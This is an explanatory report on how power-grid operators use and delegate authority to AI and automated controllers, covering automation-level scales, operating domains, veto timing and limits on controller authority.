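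ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that update these forecasts every hour and look up to a week ahead. The tools average the results of several machine-learning models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. These forecasts can't operate equipment, but errors in them can mislead the people who do. If a 100-megawatt battery holds 50 megawatt-hours instead of the forecast 200, it can run at full power for only half an hour instead of two hours.

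ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, some of which could go unnoticed for more than six months. It listed using language models to advise operators in real time as only a potential application. It said AI adoption had been slow partly because the results are hard to interpret, and it called for work on incomplete and inconsistent data.

GridOptions, a tool developed at the Dutch-German transmission system operator TenneT, searches for ways to relieve congestion by switching lines and substation connections. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. One of them works for TenneT, so the claim isn't independent.

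GridOptions offers the operator several good solutions that differ from one another, with evidence for and against each, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. For example, one option might remove an overload completely with five switching operations, while another removes most of it with two. The operator might prefer the second during a storm, when each extra operation is another thing that could go wrong. This design is meant to keep operators from trusting the software too much or ignoring it. Deployment alone doesn't show that the design works; that would require evidence about the decisions operators make with and without the tool. GridOptions works in open loop, so a person must carry out the chosen option.

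Language-model agents are at an earlier stage. At RTE, Picault and Goubet have connected them to a grid simulator through an interface with 34 tools. An agent can load a network model, remove a line, calculate the flows and summarise any violated limits. In preliminary tests, an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test networks and on models as large as RTE's real grid. They have not yet measured how often the agents make mistakes, and they list several problems to solve before operational use.

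The agents can change the simulated network but not the real one. Their output omits some limit violations, because a full analysis produces more results than a language model can take in at once, so the interface first filters out the violations it classes as unimportant. The expert can retrieve the full results, but must think to do so. Picault and Goubet also want the expert to approve the agent's plan before it starts and again when the study enters a new round of actions.

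Government programmes may speed up this work. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform and AI models for scientific research. It doesn't authorise software to operate grid equipment.

AI that chooses actions for a grid has a longer history in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant built around an agent that learned by trial and error on a simulated grid with 118 substations. An earlier version won a 2022 competition that RTE initiated. For day-ahead plans, a version that could both switch lines and change power-station output needed about a fifth as many output changes as a version that couldn't switch lines, and it left slightly less congestion.

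Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested the switching plans against wind output that differed from the forecast. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small number made it much worse, with overloads that they called potentially disastrous. If one of those actions caused a blackout, the average saving would matter little to a system operator. They wrote that there was "still a long way to a real control room", and their assistant left the final choice to the operator.

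### What system operators have been willing to delegate

The tasks first delegated to machines are mostly narrow, fast and fixed in advance. A distance relay can open its own breakers and a load-shedding relay can disconnect its own block of customers, and engineers can work out beforehand what either will do at any given measurement. Machine-learning systems have broader tasks and mostly advise operators.

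Speed is only part of the reason these functions are automated. No person could act fast enough to replace a protection relay, but control rooms can restore customers by hand after a fault, and many still do. Secondary frequency control is also slow enough for people to follow. These slower functions suit delegation because they have a clear measure of success and few permitted actions, most of which an operator can reverse.

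NAZA partly departs from this pattern, because it calculates its response instead of looking it up. Artelys presents this as an advantage over traditional remedial action schemes, which it calls hard to maintain, uncoordinated and unable to adapt to situations that nobody configured in advance. Artelys has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the criticism is plausible for a region where new wind farms keep connecting. Engineers still set the zone, the limits and the kinds of action, and the software chooses only the amounts and locations.

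The type of action may matter as much as whether the software learned its behaviour. Curtailing a wind farm that feeds an overloaded line reduces the flow by a fairly predictable amount. Switching a line redirects power across the network and can overload other equipment, so it is harder to delegate to any controller. The learned systems also tend to plan for the next day or the next decade, when a person has time to check the result and removing the approval step gains less.

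## What levels of automation have been proposed for power grids?

In July 2020 the power engineering society (ETG) of VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, published a scale of six levels for grid control, modelled on SAE's levels for cars. The paper, *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, also grades the functions that control centres were using at the time and sets out a roadmap to 2030.

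VDE ETG gives two reasons for more automation besides the growing number of devices and the strain on existing lines. Companies want to limit the number of staff they need, and regulators want those companies to interfere as little as possible with markets and renewable generation. *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung* (2021), a conference paper that presents the levels, adds that engineers need fixed definitions before they can discuss automation systematically.

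### The six levels

| Level | Name | What it means | What it grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Operators decide on settings from measurements and apply them by remote control | Nothing automated |
| 0a | Observability | Operators can monitor the state of the grid | |
| 0b | Controllability | Operators can change it with remotely controlled equipment | |
| 1 | Assistance | Software calculates in the background, all the time or on request | One function |
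| 1a | Awareness | It gives operators information | |
| 1b | Decision support | It proposes actions, and operators decide whether to carry them out | |
| 2 | Partial automation | An operator starts the function, which then acts without further approval | One function |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The function starts itself when a condition set by the operator occurs, then acts without further approval | One function |
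| 4 | High automation | Conditional automation covers a very large number of the necessary functions, and operators step in for rare disturbances | The whole system |
| 5 | Full automation | People set the targets, conditions and rules and start the system, but no operator is needed | The whole system |

Suppose a line would reach 110 per cent of its limit if the line next to it failed. Moving 200 megawatts of generation from a northern power station to a southern one, which engineers call redispatch, would solve the problem. At level 0, the operator can read the flows and send commands but has to spot the danger and work out the remedy unaided. At level 1a, software reports the possible overload. At level 1b, it also proposes moving the 200 megawatts and waits for the operator's decision.

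At level 2, the operator looks at the grid in the morning, judges that a redispatch function should run, and switches it on. The function then sends orders to power stations by itself. At level 3, the function switches itself on whenever a predicted flow exceeds the limit. The human decision therefore happens earlier at level 3, possibly months before the function runs, and the condition the operator set has to work on days that nobody anticipated.

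Dividing level 0 is a useful addition to the driving levels. A driver can nearly always see the road and turn the wheel, but a control room may have no measurements from a local network and no switches it can operate there. Software can't manage such a network until somebody installs equipment to measure and control it.

The scale has no separate level for a machine that acts unless a person objects, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. A redispatch function that displays its plan for five minutes before carrying it out would be at level 2 or 3, as would one that acts immediately. Overloads often allow some minutes for a response, so a designer might well want to distinguish the two.

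### What control centres used in 2020

VDE ETG found functions at levels 0 to 3 and none above. The table gives some of its examples.

| Level | Functions in use |
|---|---|
| 0a | Measuring voltages and flows; exchanging data with other companies' control centres |
| 0b | Operating switches remotely; calling on manual reserves |
| 1a | Contingency analysis; forecasts of demand and renewable output |
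| 1b | Congestion management; planning which equipment to disconnect for maintenance |
| 2 | Stored switching programmes; load shedding ordered by an operator |
| 3 | Protection relays and special protection schemes; automatic tap changers; primary and secondary frequency control; under-frequency load shedding |

Load shedding appears at two levels because it can start in two ways. In the level 2 version, which VDE ETG calls manual, an operator orders a cut of a certain size, but software divides it among the network areas and carries it out. At level 3, relays disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far.

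Of the 32 functions that VDE ETG lists, 11 are at level 3 and only two at level 2. None of the functions for controlling voltage and frequency or for restoring supply is at level 1 or 2. Engineers evidently automated most of these functions because people couldn't have done the work, rather than moving them up the scale one level at a time. Kayser, Schlegel and Westermann make the same point about grid automation in general in *Neue EnergieNetzStruktURen für die Energiewende*, the final report of a research project at the Technical University of Ilmenau. They write that automation mostly exists where a task is too frequent, complex, fast or continuous for human staff, and that efficiency has seldom been the reason for it.

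Some of the grades are debatable. VDE ETG puts secondary frequency control at level 3, but it normally runs all the time and an operator can switch it on and off, which sounds more like level 2. VDE ETG also puts weather-dependent line ratings at level 3. These raise or lower the permitted current on a line as the weather changes, but they don't operate any equipment. A mistake could still be serious, because operators and other software would rely on the wrong limit.

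Another level 3 function restores supply in local networks after a cable fault, typically using sensors and remotely controlled switches at three points. VDE ETG's description doesn't make clear whether a person or software gives the switching commands. If a person does, the function belongs at level 0b.

The grades, which VDE ETG based on the more advanced companies, also vary with voltage, so a single level for the German grid would have meant very little. In 2020 German control centres could monitor and operate most of the high-voltage network remotely. For medium-voltage local networks, control-centre staff mostly telephoned crews to tell them which switches to operate, then updated their own diagrams. Very few low-voltage networks were run from a control centre.

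### The roadmap to 2030

VDE ETG expected several functions to move up within ten years and added some new ones.

| Function | Level in 2020 | Expected level by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion management | 1b | 3 |
| Assessing the grid's stability in real time | 1b | 3 |
| Calling on manual reserves | 0b | 3 |
| Analysing faults, and partly clearing them | 1b | 2 |
| Exchanging information with electricity markets | 0b | 2 |
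| Redispatching renewable generators | New | 3 |
| Running part of the network as an island after a disturbance | New | 3 |
| Preventing voltage collapse by reducing demand | New | 2 |
| Planning the next steps after a blackout | New | 1b |

The target is for these functions to be ready for companies to introduce, so a function could meet it in 2030 even if only a few control centres used it.

In 2020, congestion management software typically suggested which generators to turn up or down, and an operator gave final approval. In the roadmap, the operator sets limits in advance, such as how heavily each line may be loaded. The software then chooses the actions and approves them itself, at least some of the time. VDE ETG also wanted the software to find and carry out changes to the network's switching, which is more demanding than automatic redispatch because the effects of switching are harder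 to predict.

VDE ETG was more cautious about functions that involve several companies, for which it considered level 2 a reasonable medium-term goal. In 2020 a transmission system operator could ask a distribution company to take action, but the operator's software couldn't send commands directly to the distribution company's control system. The company that operated the equipment always checked the request first. At level 3, that company would have to accept in advance that an event on another company's network could trigger actions on its own network.

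VDE ETG expected parts of the distribution network, particularly the local networks, to reach level 4 in normal operation by 2030, but it didn't expect any company to automate its whole grid to level 4 or 5 by then. The local networks were the least automated in 2020, so they would have to become more automated than the transmission grid. That is plausible because there are far too many local networks for people to run individually, and a mistake in one affects far fewer customers than a mistake in the transmission grid. However, the companies first have to install the measuring equipment and remote controls.

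Progress since 2020 has depended on the type of action. France's zonal automata would be at level 3, since they respond to an overload by curtailing wind and solar farms without human approval. They show that level 3 congestion management is possible when the zone is small and the action is fairly predictable. GridOptions, TenneT's tool for relieving congestion by switching, is at level 1b. It suggests actions up to a day ahead, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that its first version covered only a limited area and certain kinds of action so that it could be developed quickly.

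German companies were still testing several functions from the roadmap in 2026. VDE ETG's *Hochautomatisierter Netzbetrieb* (2026), the programme of a conference in Dortmund that May, includes a talk on field tests of signals between transmission and distribution companies. Because the signals adjust generation after a failure, the companies can load their equipment more heavily before one occurs. If no operator approves each adjustment, this would be level 3 across company boundaries, which is more than the roadmap expected. In another talk, the distribution company Netze BW asks whether a self-restoring network is a showcase or a business case. The programme shows only what companies are working on, so it is weak evidence of how well these functions perform.

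VDE ETG has also been revising the levels. According to *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024), a conference talk abstract, a team was updating the levels and the roadmap and had first results to present in June 2024, but the abstract doesn't describe any changes. Martin Braun, who led the 2020 paper, opened the 2026 conference with a talk on the levels and the roadmap. No revised edition seems to have appeared, so the 2020 definitions are still the ones to use.

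### Do the driving levels carry over?

The grid levels have the same numbers as SAE's and similar names, but the two scales use different criteria to separate levels. SAE defines level 3 by who takes over. The car does all the driving, and a person must be ready to respond if the car signals for it. VDE ETG defines level 3 by how the function starts and doesn't require anybody to be ready. VDE ETG's level 2 doesn't require anybody to watch.

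Automatic emergency braking would rank above adaptive cruise control on VDE ETG's scale, but it ranks below it on SAE's. Emergency braking starts by itself when it detects an imminent collision and acts without approval, so it would be at level 3 by VDE ETG's definition, whereas SAE puts it at level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which the driver switches on, would be at level 2 on VDE ETG's scale and is at level 1 on SAE's.

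Protection relays are at level 3 on the grid scale, although SAE's reasoning would also put them at level 0. No person could act fast enough to replace a failed relay, and the usual backup is another relay, which disconnects a larger part of the network. Level 3 on the grid scale therefore does not imply that a person is ready to take over, as it does on the driving scale.

VDE ETG considers fallback important but discusses it separately from the levels. It says that automated grids always need a fallback for when information or communication technology fails, which can be a safe operating state, a redundant automatic system, or trained staff. Two functions at level 3 can therefore have different fallbacks. The level doesn't describe the operating domain either. The condition that starts a level 3 function determines when it should act, but not when it should stop or stay off, for instance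 because its measurements are unreliable.

The human role is clearer at level 4, where grid automation handles normal operation and common faults and calls in an operator for rare disturbances. This resembles the human role at SAE's level 3, not its level 4, because a level 4 car can't depend on a person to step in.

This mismatch probably comes from VDE ETG's short summary of the driving levels, which it based on SAE's 2018 edition. The summary describes a level 4 car as handing over to the driver when it meets a task it can't manage. This leaves out the requirement that separates level 4 from level 3, that the car must cope if the driver doesn't take over. VDE ETG appears to have carried the same handover into its level 4 for grids.

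Even the comparison with SAE's level 3 is too favorable, because a level 3 car keeps driving for several seconds after it alerts the driver to take over. VDE ETG doesn't specify how much warning the grid operator would get, or what would keep the grid within its limits until the operator understood the disturbance.

The other large difference is that what VDE ETG grades changes between levels 3 and 4. SAE grades one feature at a time at every level, but a single function can't get above level 3 on the grid scale. One of France's zonal automata would stay at level 3 whether it dealt with every failure in its zone for twenty years or needed intervention every week.

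Level 4 also has no clear threshold. VDE ETG requires conditional automation for "a very large number" (translated literally) of the necessary functions, but doesn't say how many. In its roadmap, 16 of 38 functions are at level 3 by 2030. That is less than half, but nine of the others are only measurements, communication links and remote controls, for which level 3 would make little sense. Setting a minimum percentage wouldn't solve the problem, because a grid could automate 35 minor functions and leave the three hardest to people.

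VDE ETG does not consistently distinguish level 3 from level 4. Its long-term goal for high-voltage grids is conditional automation of a very large number of functions, with normal operation and common faults automated and operators called in for rare, complex disturbances. This description repeats its definition of level 4 almost word for word, but VDE ETG calls it level 3 and considers it achievable for many groups of functions by the 2030s. A company that reached this goal could therefore report either level.

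These problems matter most when somebody uses a level's number without its definition. Within a single control centre, the distinction between software that advises, software that acts once started and software that starts automatically is clear enough to be useful. It also covers the decision a system operator has to make for a redispatch function, which is whether the software may send orders without approval. The comparison with cars adds little and wrongly suggests that the levels provide a fallback.

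### When several functions work together

A practical tool often contains several functions at different levels of automation. Kayser and colleagues worked through the example of a tool that schedules generators to supply reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering any net energy, and operators use it to raise or lower the voltage.

At level 0, the operator chooses the generators by hand. At level 1b, software suggests which ones to use. At level 2, software carries out the schedule, and the operator steps in only if something departs from normal operation. At level 3, the software also corrects for network faults, wrong forecasts and generators that fail to deliver, so the operator only has to define the conditions that trigger a correction.

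Kayser and colleagues read the levels differently from VDE ETG. They give the operator a fallback role at level 2 and treat level 3 as the ability to deal with faults, neither of which VDE ETG's definitions mention. A function that starts when a condition is met but can't cope with a failed generator would be at level 3 by VDE ETG's definition, and arguably at level 2 by Kayser and colleagues'. The change is sensible because an operator needs to know what happens when something goes wrong, but it means that the same level number can describe different abilities.

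Kayser and colleagues rate a whole tool by its most automated part. A tool could be at level 3 because it responds to faults automatically, even if a person still approved its routine schedule every day. EASA also applies the highest level to a whole system, but it does so to decide how much evidence an applicant must provide. The VDE levels have no such requirement, so the same rule mainly makes a tool sound more automated.

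For this tool, they consider level 2 necessary because the task is frequent and complex, but level 3 optional because operators would rarely need it. They don't assume the highest level is best, and they want companies to measure the benefit before deciding.

At level 4, many such tools would run at the same time, and they would have few quantities to control, mainly active power (the part that delivers energy) and reactive power. Kayser and colleagues warn that their goals could conflict. For example, suppose a line can carry 100 megavolt-amperes, the unit for active and reactive power combined. A wind farm sends 90 megawatts of active power through it. The local voltage is low, so a voltage controller asks the farm for 50 megavars of reactive power. The load on the line is now

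$$\sqrt{90^2 + 50^2} \approx 103$$

which is 3 per cent too much. A congestion controller can fix this by cutting the farm's active power to about 87 megawatts, which wastes wind energy. Or it can cut the reactive power, in which case the voltage falls and the voltage controller asks for more. Each controller is doing its own job correctly, and each could be at level 3.

Kayser and colleagues suggest an automatic supervisor that ranks the goals and intervenes quickly if two tools conflict. The operator would not have to resolve these conflicts, but somebody must decide the ranking beforehand, and the supervisor is one more component that can fail. They also found that missing technical standards and unsettled liability discourage companies from moving to higher levels of automation. VDE ETG likewise left open who would be liable, and how to include complex automatic functions in the calculations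 that check a grid's security in advance.

### Modes of interaction

Leyli-abadi and colleagues use three modes instead of numbered levels to describe how humans and AI can work together in electricity, rail and air traffic control.

In "AI-assisted full human control", AI gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but a person carries out every action. This corresponds to levels 1a and 1b of the VDE scale. GridOptions offers only this mode.

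In "joint human-AI decision-making", the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. For example, the operator might deal with an overload in the north while the AI deals with one in the south. Each must receive information about what the other is doing. The VDE levels have no equivalent, because they describe a function as either waiting for approval or acting on its own. A control room could assign VDE levels to the AI's overload function and the operator's tools without recording how the operator and the AI avoid switching the same line.

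In "full AI-based control", which is not level 5 despite its name, the operator combines simple automatic functions to complete a task, ideally without having to intervene in any of them. An operator who selects "keep this region's voltage within limits" and lets the software do the rest would be using this mode, but the function would only be at level 2 of the VDE scale. If a fault occurs, the system must be able to return to a lower level of automation and let the operator control individual actions. The mode's description thus includes a fallback, which is an advantage over the VDE levels, but the requirement will be hard to meet if the fault leaves only a few seconds to respond.

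Leyli-abadi and colleagues also differ from VDE ETG on when to increase automation. VDE ETG set its targets for 2030, provided that developers first test the functions thoroughly in laboratories and in the field. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set no date and would consider more advanced modes for GridOptions only after it had proved reliable, robust and explainable. They say it still needs, among other things, better measures of uncertainty and reliability. A date makes planning easier, but it can pressure a company to automate a function before there is enough evidence to support doing so.

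VDE ETG's *Better management of complexity in the power grid with AI* (2025) announces a four-stage model for introducing AI in grid control. The stages cover the process of developing and introducing a tool, which Ralf Petri, the society's managing director, said needs clear requirements, verifiable development, robust testing and controlled operation. Completing the stages doesn't give a tool any more authority, so a forecasting tool could complete all four and remain at level 1a. Nearly all the examples in the announcement, such as forecasts, estimates of the state of local networks and assistants that search technical documents, would be at level 1.

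### Particle accelerators

Operators of particle accelerators have also borrowed from SAE's levels. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels 0 to 5 for a whole facility. The table compares the upper levels with those for cars and grids.

| Level | Car | German grid scale | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drives itself, with a person ready to take over | One function starts and acts on a preset condition | Runs itself in stable conditions; people step in when the goals or conditions change |
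| 4 | Drives itself in a limited domain and provides its own fallback | Handles normal operation and common faults; people handle rare disturbances | Carries out all major procedures; people start and supervise them |
| 5 | As level 4, with an unlimited domain | Needs no operator | Needs no operator for routine operation; reaches a safe state and alerts experts if it needs repair |

Unlike a level 4 car, a level 4 accelerator still needs supervision. At level 5, the accelerator scale is more specific than the grid scale. It excludes physical repairs and requires the machine to hold a safe state until experts finish them. Unlike a grid, an accelerator can usually stay shut down until the repairs are done.

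Reimann and colleagues surveyed people attending a workshop on accelerator operations in September 2025 and received 29 complete responses. More than a third put their accelerator at level 1, and only the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was at level 4. Respondents expected almost 60 per cent of the machines to reach level 4 in about ten years, which Reimann and colleagues consider optimistic, and none expected level 5.

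The survey also offers limited evidence on whether people agree on a level. For two accelerators, two people independently gave the current level, the level after planned upgrades and the level expected in ten years. Their answers differed by one level in four of the six comparisons, even though the respondents worked with the machines and had the definitions in front of them. Some of that disagreement is about the future, and two accelerators are too few for a reliable estimate. A difference of one level would matter more on the grid scale, where the step from 1 to 2 determines whether software can act without approval.

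## How can the limits of a grid controller's authority be written down?

A system operator might approve a congestion controller at level 3 of the German scale, which lets it start by itself and act without approval. If the controller then orders three wind farms to shut down completely, the level doesn't show whether it exceeded its authority, because level 3 includes both a controller that may cut 5 megawatts and one that may cut 500. Software can't enforce the level either, because it can't determine whether an order is "level 3". It can enforce a numerical limit, such as by blocking any order for more than 60 megawatts.

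To be enforceable, a delegation must state the controller's function, its operating domain and the actions it may take, with limits on their size, rate and duration. It must also state what the controller has to report, when its authority ends, and which person is accountable for granting that authority.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose a similar list for AI systems that run operations such as supply chains and power grids. They describe a system's autonomy by the scope of its actions, its authority to commit to them, its speed, the means of overriding it, the tightness of its limits, and the effect of each action on later ones. The last of these is easy to overlook. A battery that discharges to relieve a line this afternoon may be empty this evening, so limiting only its power isn't enough. Dai and colleagues also warn that instructions in a language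 model's prompt aren't enforceable limits. A grid controller would need a separate program to check each order before it reached the equipment.

Good performance doesn't settle how much authority a controller should have. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) argues that permissions for AI agents that do research on grids have to come first, and that general scientific demonstrations don't establish them. The same software can also be given very different levels of authority. For example, Fuxjäger and colleagues' advisory assistant used an agent that was originally trained for fully autonomous control.

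### The operating domain of a car

ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), sets out how to describe a car's operational design domain. It sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes, junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections, and dynamic elements include other traffic and the car itself. The boundaries have to be objective, so "less than 5 millimetres of rain an hour" would be acceptable but "light rain" would need a definition.

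Engineers also have to decide how to treat conditions that a definition doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two options from an industry format called OpenODD. A restrictive definition excludes anything it doesn't list, and a permissive one includes anything it doesn't rule out. Engineers can choose separately for each attribute. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which puts these definitions into machine-readable form, supports only the restrictive kind.

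A restrictive definition is much safer for the layout of a grid, because twenty switches that can each be open or closed allow more than a million arrangements, and engineers may have studied only a dozen. A permissive definition might be acceptable for the time of day, because engineers can be fairly sure they have thought of every hazard.

ISO warns that no practical definition of a car's operating domain will cover everything the car meets on the road, so the car needs a fallback for when it leaves that domain. The standard doesn't set requirements for monitoring the conditions, which is a serious gap for anyone copying it for a grid controller. A rule against operating with ice on the lines is useless if the controller can't detect the ice.

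### The operating domain of a grid controller

The table adapts the road categories to a hypothetical controller that relieves overloads in a rural 110-kilovolt area by curtailing three wind farms, A, B and C. All the controller's numbers are invented.

| Condition | Nearest equivalent for a car | Limit for the invented controller |
|---|---|---|
| Operating state | None | Transmission grid in the normal or alert state |
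| Network topology | Scenery | One of 12 switch arrangements that engineers have studied |
| Measurements | The vehicle's own condition, which ISO treats in an annex | Readings under 10 seconds old that agree with the network model to within 3 megawatts |
| Weather | Environmental conditions | No icing warning, and wind below 25 metres per second |
| Communications | Connectivity, under environmental conditions | Every wind farm has answered a test signal in the last 30 seconds |
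| Neighbouring operators' actions | Other traffic | No announced switching that would change flows in the area by more than 5 megawatts |

The operating state matters because the controller relies on other power stations being able to replace the wind power it curtails, and in an emergency the grid may already be short of power. The wind limit is needed because turbines typically shut themselves down in a storm, and the controller could then wrongly count a shutdown as a response to its own order.

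Old measurements can be as harmful as missing ones. If a wind farm's output is rising by 10 megawatts a minute, a one-minute-old reading is 10 megawatts too low, and the overload may be no larger than that. The AI4REALNET project is developing an AI assistant for congestion. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the move from simulation to real operation includes alerting the operator when the data are too limited for full autonomy.

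### One controller at three levels

The rest of the delegation can be the same whether the controller advises or acts.

| Part of the delegation | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Function | Keep four 110-kilovolt lines within their limits |
| Permitted actions | Lower the maximum output of farms A, B and C, and raise it again; no switching |
| Size | At most 60 megawatts curtailed at any time |
| Rate | At most 10 megawatts a minute, up or down |
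| Duration | An operator must review any curtailment that lasts two hours |
| Withdrawal | A domain condition fails, a farm delivers less than 80 per cent of an ordered cut, or an operator switches the controller off |
| Accountable person | The head of grid operations, who signs the delegation |

Suppose one line trips on a windy day and the line beside it has to carry 112 megawatts. That line can carry 100 megawatts permanently, or up to 120 for 15 minutes. Each megawatt curtailed at farm A takes 0.8 megawatts off the line, so curtailing 15 megawatts there removes the 12-megawatt overload.

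| | Advise | Act unless vetoed | Act and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller does | Proposes the cut | Proposes the cut, waits four minutes, then orders it | Orders the cut immediately |
| Access to the wind farms | Can only read measurements | Can send orders once the wait is over | Can send orders at any time |
| If the operator does nothing | The line stays overloaded | The cut begins after four minutes | The cut has already begun |
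| Duty to report | The proposal and its expected effect | The proposal, the deadline and the result | The order, the reason and the result, within ten seconds |
| Who decides on this cut | The operator | The operator, if one is available to object | The controller, under the signed delegation |

These are roughly levels 4, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The advising version would be at level 1b on the German scale, and the other two would be at level 3.

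The four-minute wait comes from the line's 15-minute limit. The controller may need one minute to detect the overload and calculate a response. The largest permitted cut, 60 megawatts, takes six minutes at 10 megawatts a minute. If the system operator wants to keep four minutes in reserve in case the farms don't respond, the time left for a veto is

$$15 - 1 - 6 - 4 = 4 \text{ minutes}$$

If the line could carry the overload for only ten minutes, the result would be −1, leaving no time for a veto. The calculation gives only the longest possible wait, which may still be too short for an operator to understand the problem.

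A veto also works only if an operator is available to use it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a proposal for ships that adds human operators' capabilities to the operating domain. The grid controller could have a similar condition, such as requiring an operator to acknowledge each proposed action. Otherwise it would treat silence from an operator busy with another emergency as consent.

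The level can also vary with the size of the action. The controller might make cuts of up to 20 megawatts by itself, allow time for a veto on cuts between 20 and 40, and only recommend larger ones. These thresholds have to apply to the total curtailed at any time. If they applied to each order, the controller could cut 60 megawatts with three orders of 20 without allowing time for a veto.

Authority can also be withdrawn in stages. Under the arrangement that Dai and colleagues suggest, a breach narrows the permitted actions, a persistent breach switches the system to a more conservative method, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action. A named person is responsible for the response, and the system logs the conditions, the trigger, the action and the reason. The wind farms should also keep their last limits when the controller loses its authority, because releasing 60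 megawatts at once could overload the line again.

### Levels as sets of actions

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) defines each level of automation by the set of actions open to the machine. It treats control as a game in which the machine chooses from these actions, while people and the environment choose from theirs. The machine has a winning strategy if it can avoid every unsafe state whatever the other side does. If a computer search finds no such strategy, the designers typically give the machine more actions and search again.

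In the wind-farm example, the unsafe state is a line that stays overloaded for more than 15 minutes. An advising controller can only display proposals, so it has no winning strategy if the operator might ignore them. If it can also order the farms to cut their output, it has a winning strategy as long as they carry out the order. If the designers allow for a failed communication link, the controller again has no winning strategy, and they need to add something else, perhaps a device at the wind farm that reacts to local measurements.

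This gives a definite answer to whether a level provides enough authority, but the answer's reliability depends on how accurately the people involved are modelled. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car following another along a single lane. Their controller could accept the driver's choice of speed, give a hint or brake. The driver was also simulated, and they reduced it to a model with 13 states. The search found a strategy that kept the car behind the one in front, but the guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the model. They had not yet applied their procedure for improving a model that proves too simple.

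### Who may change the controller?

A controller that learns can change its behaviour while its permitted actions stay the same. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026), which covers computer systems rather than grids, distinguishes who carries out a decision (occupancy) from who may change how it is made (revision authority). Tan grades only revision authority. Self-tuning AI adjusts a program's settings, self-rewriting AI replaces the program but keeps its design, and self-architecting AI changes the design. People decide the system's purpose at every grade.

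For example, the wind-farm controller might update its estimate of each farm's effect every night. If its figure for farm A fell from 0.8 to 0.5, it would respond to the same 12-megawatt overload by cutting 24 megawatts instead of 15. That cut is within the 60-megawatt limit, but engineers didn't test that response. A delegation should therefore list the settings that the controller may revise and the range allowed for each. The controller must not be able to change the limits themselves, since it could then exceed 60 megawatts by raising the limit.

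Tan also requires a self-rewriting system to have a way to detect that adjusting the settings no longer helps, a check on every new version, and a verified fallback that contains no AI. An AI that rewrites the program when an engineer asks has less authority than one that decides for itself when a rewrite is necessary.

Tan counts only revision authority as autonomy, so a protection relay has none, and neither does a neural network that can't retrain itself. This usefully corrects scales that record only who acts, but it suits computers better than grids. Tan assumes that individual run-time decisions have tiny stakes, such as which item to drop from a cache. A single order to open a breaker can black out a town, so a grid delegation has to limit the orders a controller can give as well as the revisions it can make.

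### When controllers interfere with each other

The voltage and congestion controllers in the earlier example had conflicting goals, but controllers with the same goal can also interfere with each other. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 110, and the controllers at both ends have authority to correct it. Each detects the 10-megawatt overload and cuts 10 megawatts of wind power that flows through the line, so the flow drops to 90. Each then detects 10 megawatts of spare capacity and restores the wind power it cut, and the flow returns to 110. This can repeat indefinitely without either controller exceeding its authority, whereas one controller alone would have brought the flow to 100 and left it there. The system operator could prevent the problem by making one controller responsible for the line or by having each correct half the error.

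Dai and colleagues use a similar problem in supply chains, the bullwhip effect, as an example of sensible local decisions making a whole system unstable. Shops, wholesalers and factories each react reasonably to delayed information, but the swings in their orders grow along the chain.

Small permissions can also add up to a large one. A loss of 60 megawatts hardly affects the frequency in Continental Europe, but 50 controllers with that limit could together remove 3,000 megawatts, as much as the sudden loss that the region's fast reserves have to cover. A faulty software update might make them all do so within six minutes. The rate limit would give slower reserves time to help, but testing the failure of one controller at a time would never reveal the danger.

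### Simulating a grid with many AI users

Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens as more companies on a grid use AI, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. In the simulated game, generators chose how much power to produce, and load aggregators chose how much consumption to take on. Each player had its own costs or revenue, and all shared a penalty if generation and consumption didn't match.

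The players moved one at a time in random order, and a simulated communication failure sometimes made a player keep its previous choice. Otherwise, a player chose action $a$ from its set of options $A$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{T u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the player's payoff and $T$ determines how strongly it favours better options. Players therefore usually chose well but occasionally chose badly. Those with AI could pick any action, while those without it could pick only actions close to their current one.

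Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number of AI users. The best possible score for the whole grid was about zero. With one or three AI users of each type, the average final scores were about −15,000 and −16,000. With six, ten or twelve, the score improved faster at first, but more and more runs then moved towards a stable, much worse result of about −4.5 million.

The slide began when a player with the full range of options made a large, bad change. The next player might be the wrong type to correct it, be able to make only small changes, or make another mistake. Players without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct. Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that let players act more often, stay connected more reliably or choose the best option more consistently, and none of these abilities caused the slide.

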